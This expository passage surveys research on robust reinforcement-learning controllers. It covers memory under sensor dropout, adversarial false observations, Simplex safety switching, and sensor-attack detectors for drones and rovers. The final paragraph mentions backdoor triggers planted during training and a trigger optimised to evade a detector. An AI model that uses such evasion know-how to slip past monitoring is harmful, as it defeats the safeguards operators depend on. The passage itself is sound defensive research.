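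A policy can rely heavily on its memory when a sensor fails. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) reports an example from robot air hockey, though no attacker was involved. When tracking of the puck dropped out for 400 milliseconds, a recurrent policy saved 96.9% of shots and a memoryless one saved 33.3%. The two policies were trained differently, so a second test gives better evidence of memory's role. Wiping the recurrent policy's memory at the start of each dropout cut its save rate from 96.0% to 50.2%.

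An attacker can exploit memory too. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, calculated the best play for both sides when agent and adversary can each use the whole history. In a 12-decision version of Freeway, the agent's expected score was 0.857 with no adversary, 0.759 when neither side had memory and 0.817 when both did, so giving both sides memory recovered about three fifths of the loss. In a smaller game, however, memory lowered the agent's value from 0.25 to 0, because the adversary could choose its false observations to suit the agent's first move.

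The original SA-MDP paper left open whether a policy with memory could be best from every starting state in its three-state example. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that no such policy exists. Their algorithm is practical only for short tasks, because every two extra steps multiply the computing time by 20 to 30.

False information can also keep affecting a controller after the attack ends. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) found that one abnormal observation could stay in a recurrent network's memory and disturb its actions long afterwards. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), researchers gave robot policies the history of an episode with the opposite target but left the current input correct. Each policy went for the wrong target in all 48 trials.

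### Switching when a detector fires

Engineers have long used the Simplex architecture, which *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes as a high-performance controller that normally runs the machine, a simpler backup controller with safety guarantees, and a decision module that switches between them. The machine loses no nominal return while the high-performance controller runs it.

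The switching rule can reintroduce caution. It usually relies on an estimate of the states from which the safe controller could still recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that a common estimate, a fixed ellipsoid, is conservative for nonlinear systems. With such an estimate, the system switches to the safe controller earlier than it needs to.

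An attack detector can trigger the change in caution when the threat is a sensor attack. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) compares using a robust controller to operate drones and rovers all the time with switching to it only after an alarm. The percentages are the share of attempted violations, such as leaving a permitted area, that succeeded.

| | Always on | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
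| Training time | about 20 hours | about 5 hours |
| Violations, obvious attacks | 14.8% | 13.5% |
| Violations, stealthy attacks | 18.7% | 14.8% |

The version that waits for an alarm also brought vehicles back to safety three times as fast. It has less to learn because it never has to fly in normal conditions. The researchers also simulated 500 missions without an attack, deliberately setting off false alarms to activate the standby controller, and neither version broke a limit. They counted violations but not flying time, so the results do not show whether the always-on controller was slower. In trials on a real drone and a real rover, with 20 attacked missions each, the standby version completed 90% of the drone's missions and 100% of the rover's.

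*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) measured how much false alarms degrade nominal performance. In simulated drone missions with a 15 km/h wind and no attacker, three methods based on existing detectors started a needless recovery in 15–20% of missions, which added more than 10% to mission time on average. The paper's method, DeLorean, checks which sensors are behaving abnormally over several time steps before it reacts. It reduced the delay to about 1% and needless recoveries to 5%, though each method was tested on only 20 missions, so 5% is one mission.

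False alarms at such rates can outweigh the benefit of switching. If the doorway robot drove slowly after every alarm, a 20% false-alarm rate would make it lose an average of 0.8 points per clear gap. The worst-case rule with an ε of 10 centimetres loses only 0.4, and it is always on. When attacks are rare, most alarms are false. If one mission in 1,000 is attacked and 5% of the others raise an alarm, the vehicle reacts to about 50 false alarms for every real attack.

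Identifying the compromised sensor also makes the response to a real attack less cautious. An earlier recovery method treats every sensor as compromised after an alarm, and it lengthened missions by 14.5% when only one sensor was under attack. DeLorean kept using the sensors that were not under attack and lengthened missions by 2.4%. When all five types of sensor were under attack, both methods lengthened missions by 12.6%.

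A detector that waits for stronger evidence raises fewer false alarms but gives an attacker more time. In the DeLorean experiments, gradual attacks on GPS went unnoticed for 15 to 18 seconds, long enough for a drone flying at 10 metres per second to cover at least 150 metres. An attacker can also design false readings to look normal, as the image-generating attack on Pong and Freeway did. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training, against a trigger optimised to escape it. On the Atari game Breakout, the updated detector scored 0.837 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The designer of a controller that relies on it would still have to accept some missed attacks or some slowdowns when there was no attack.
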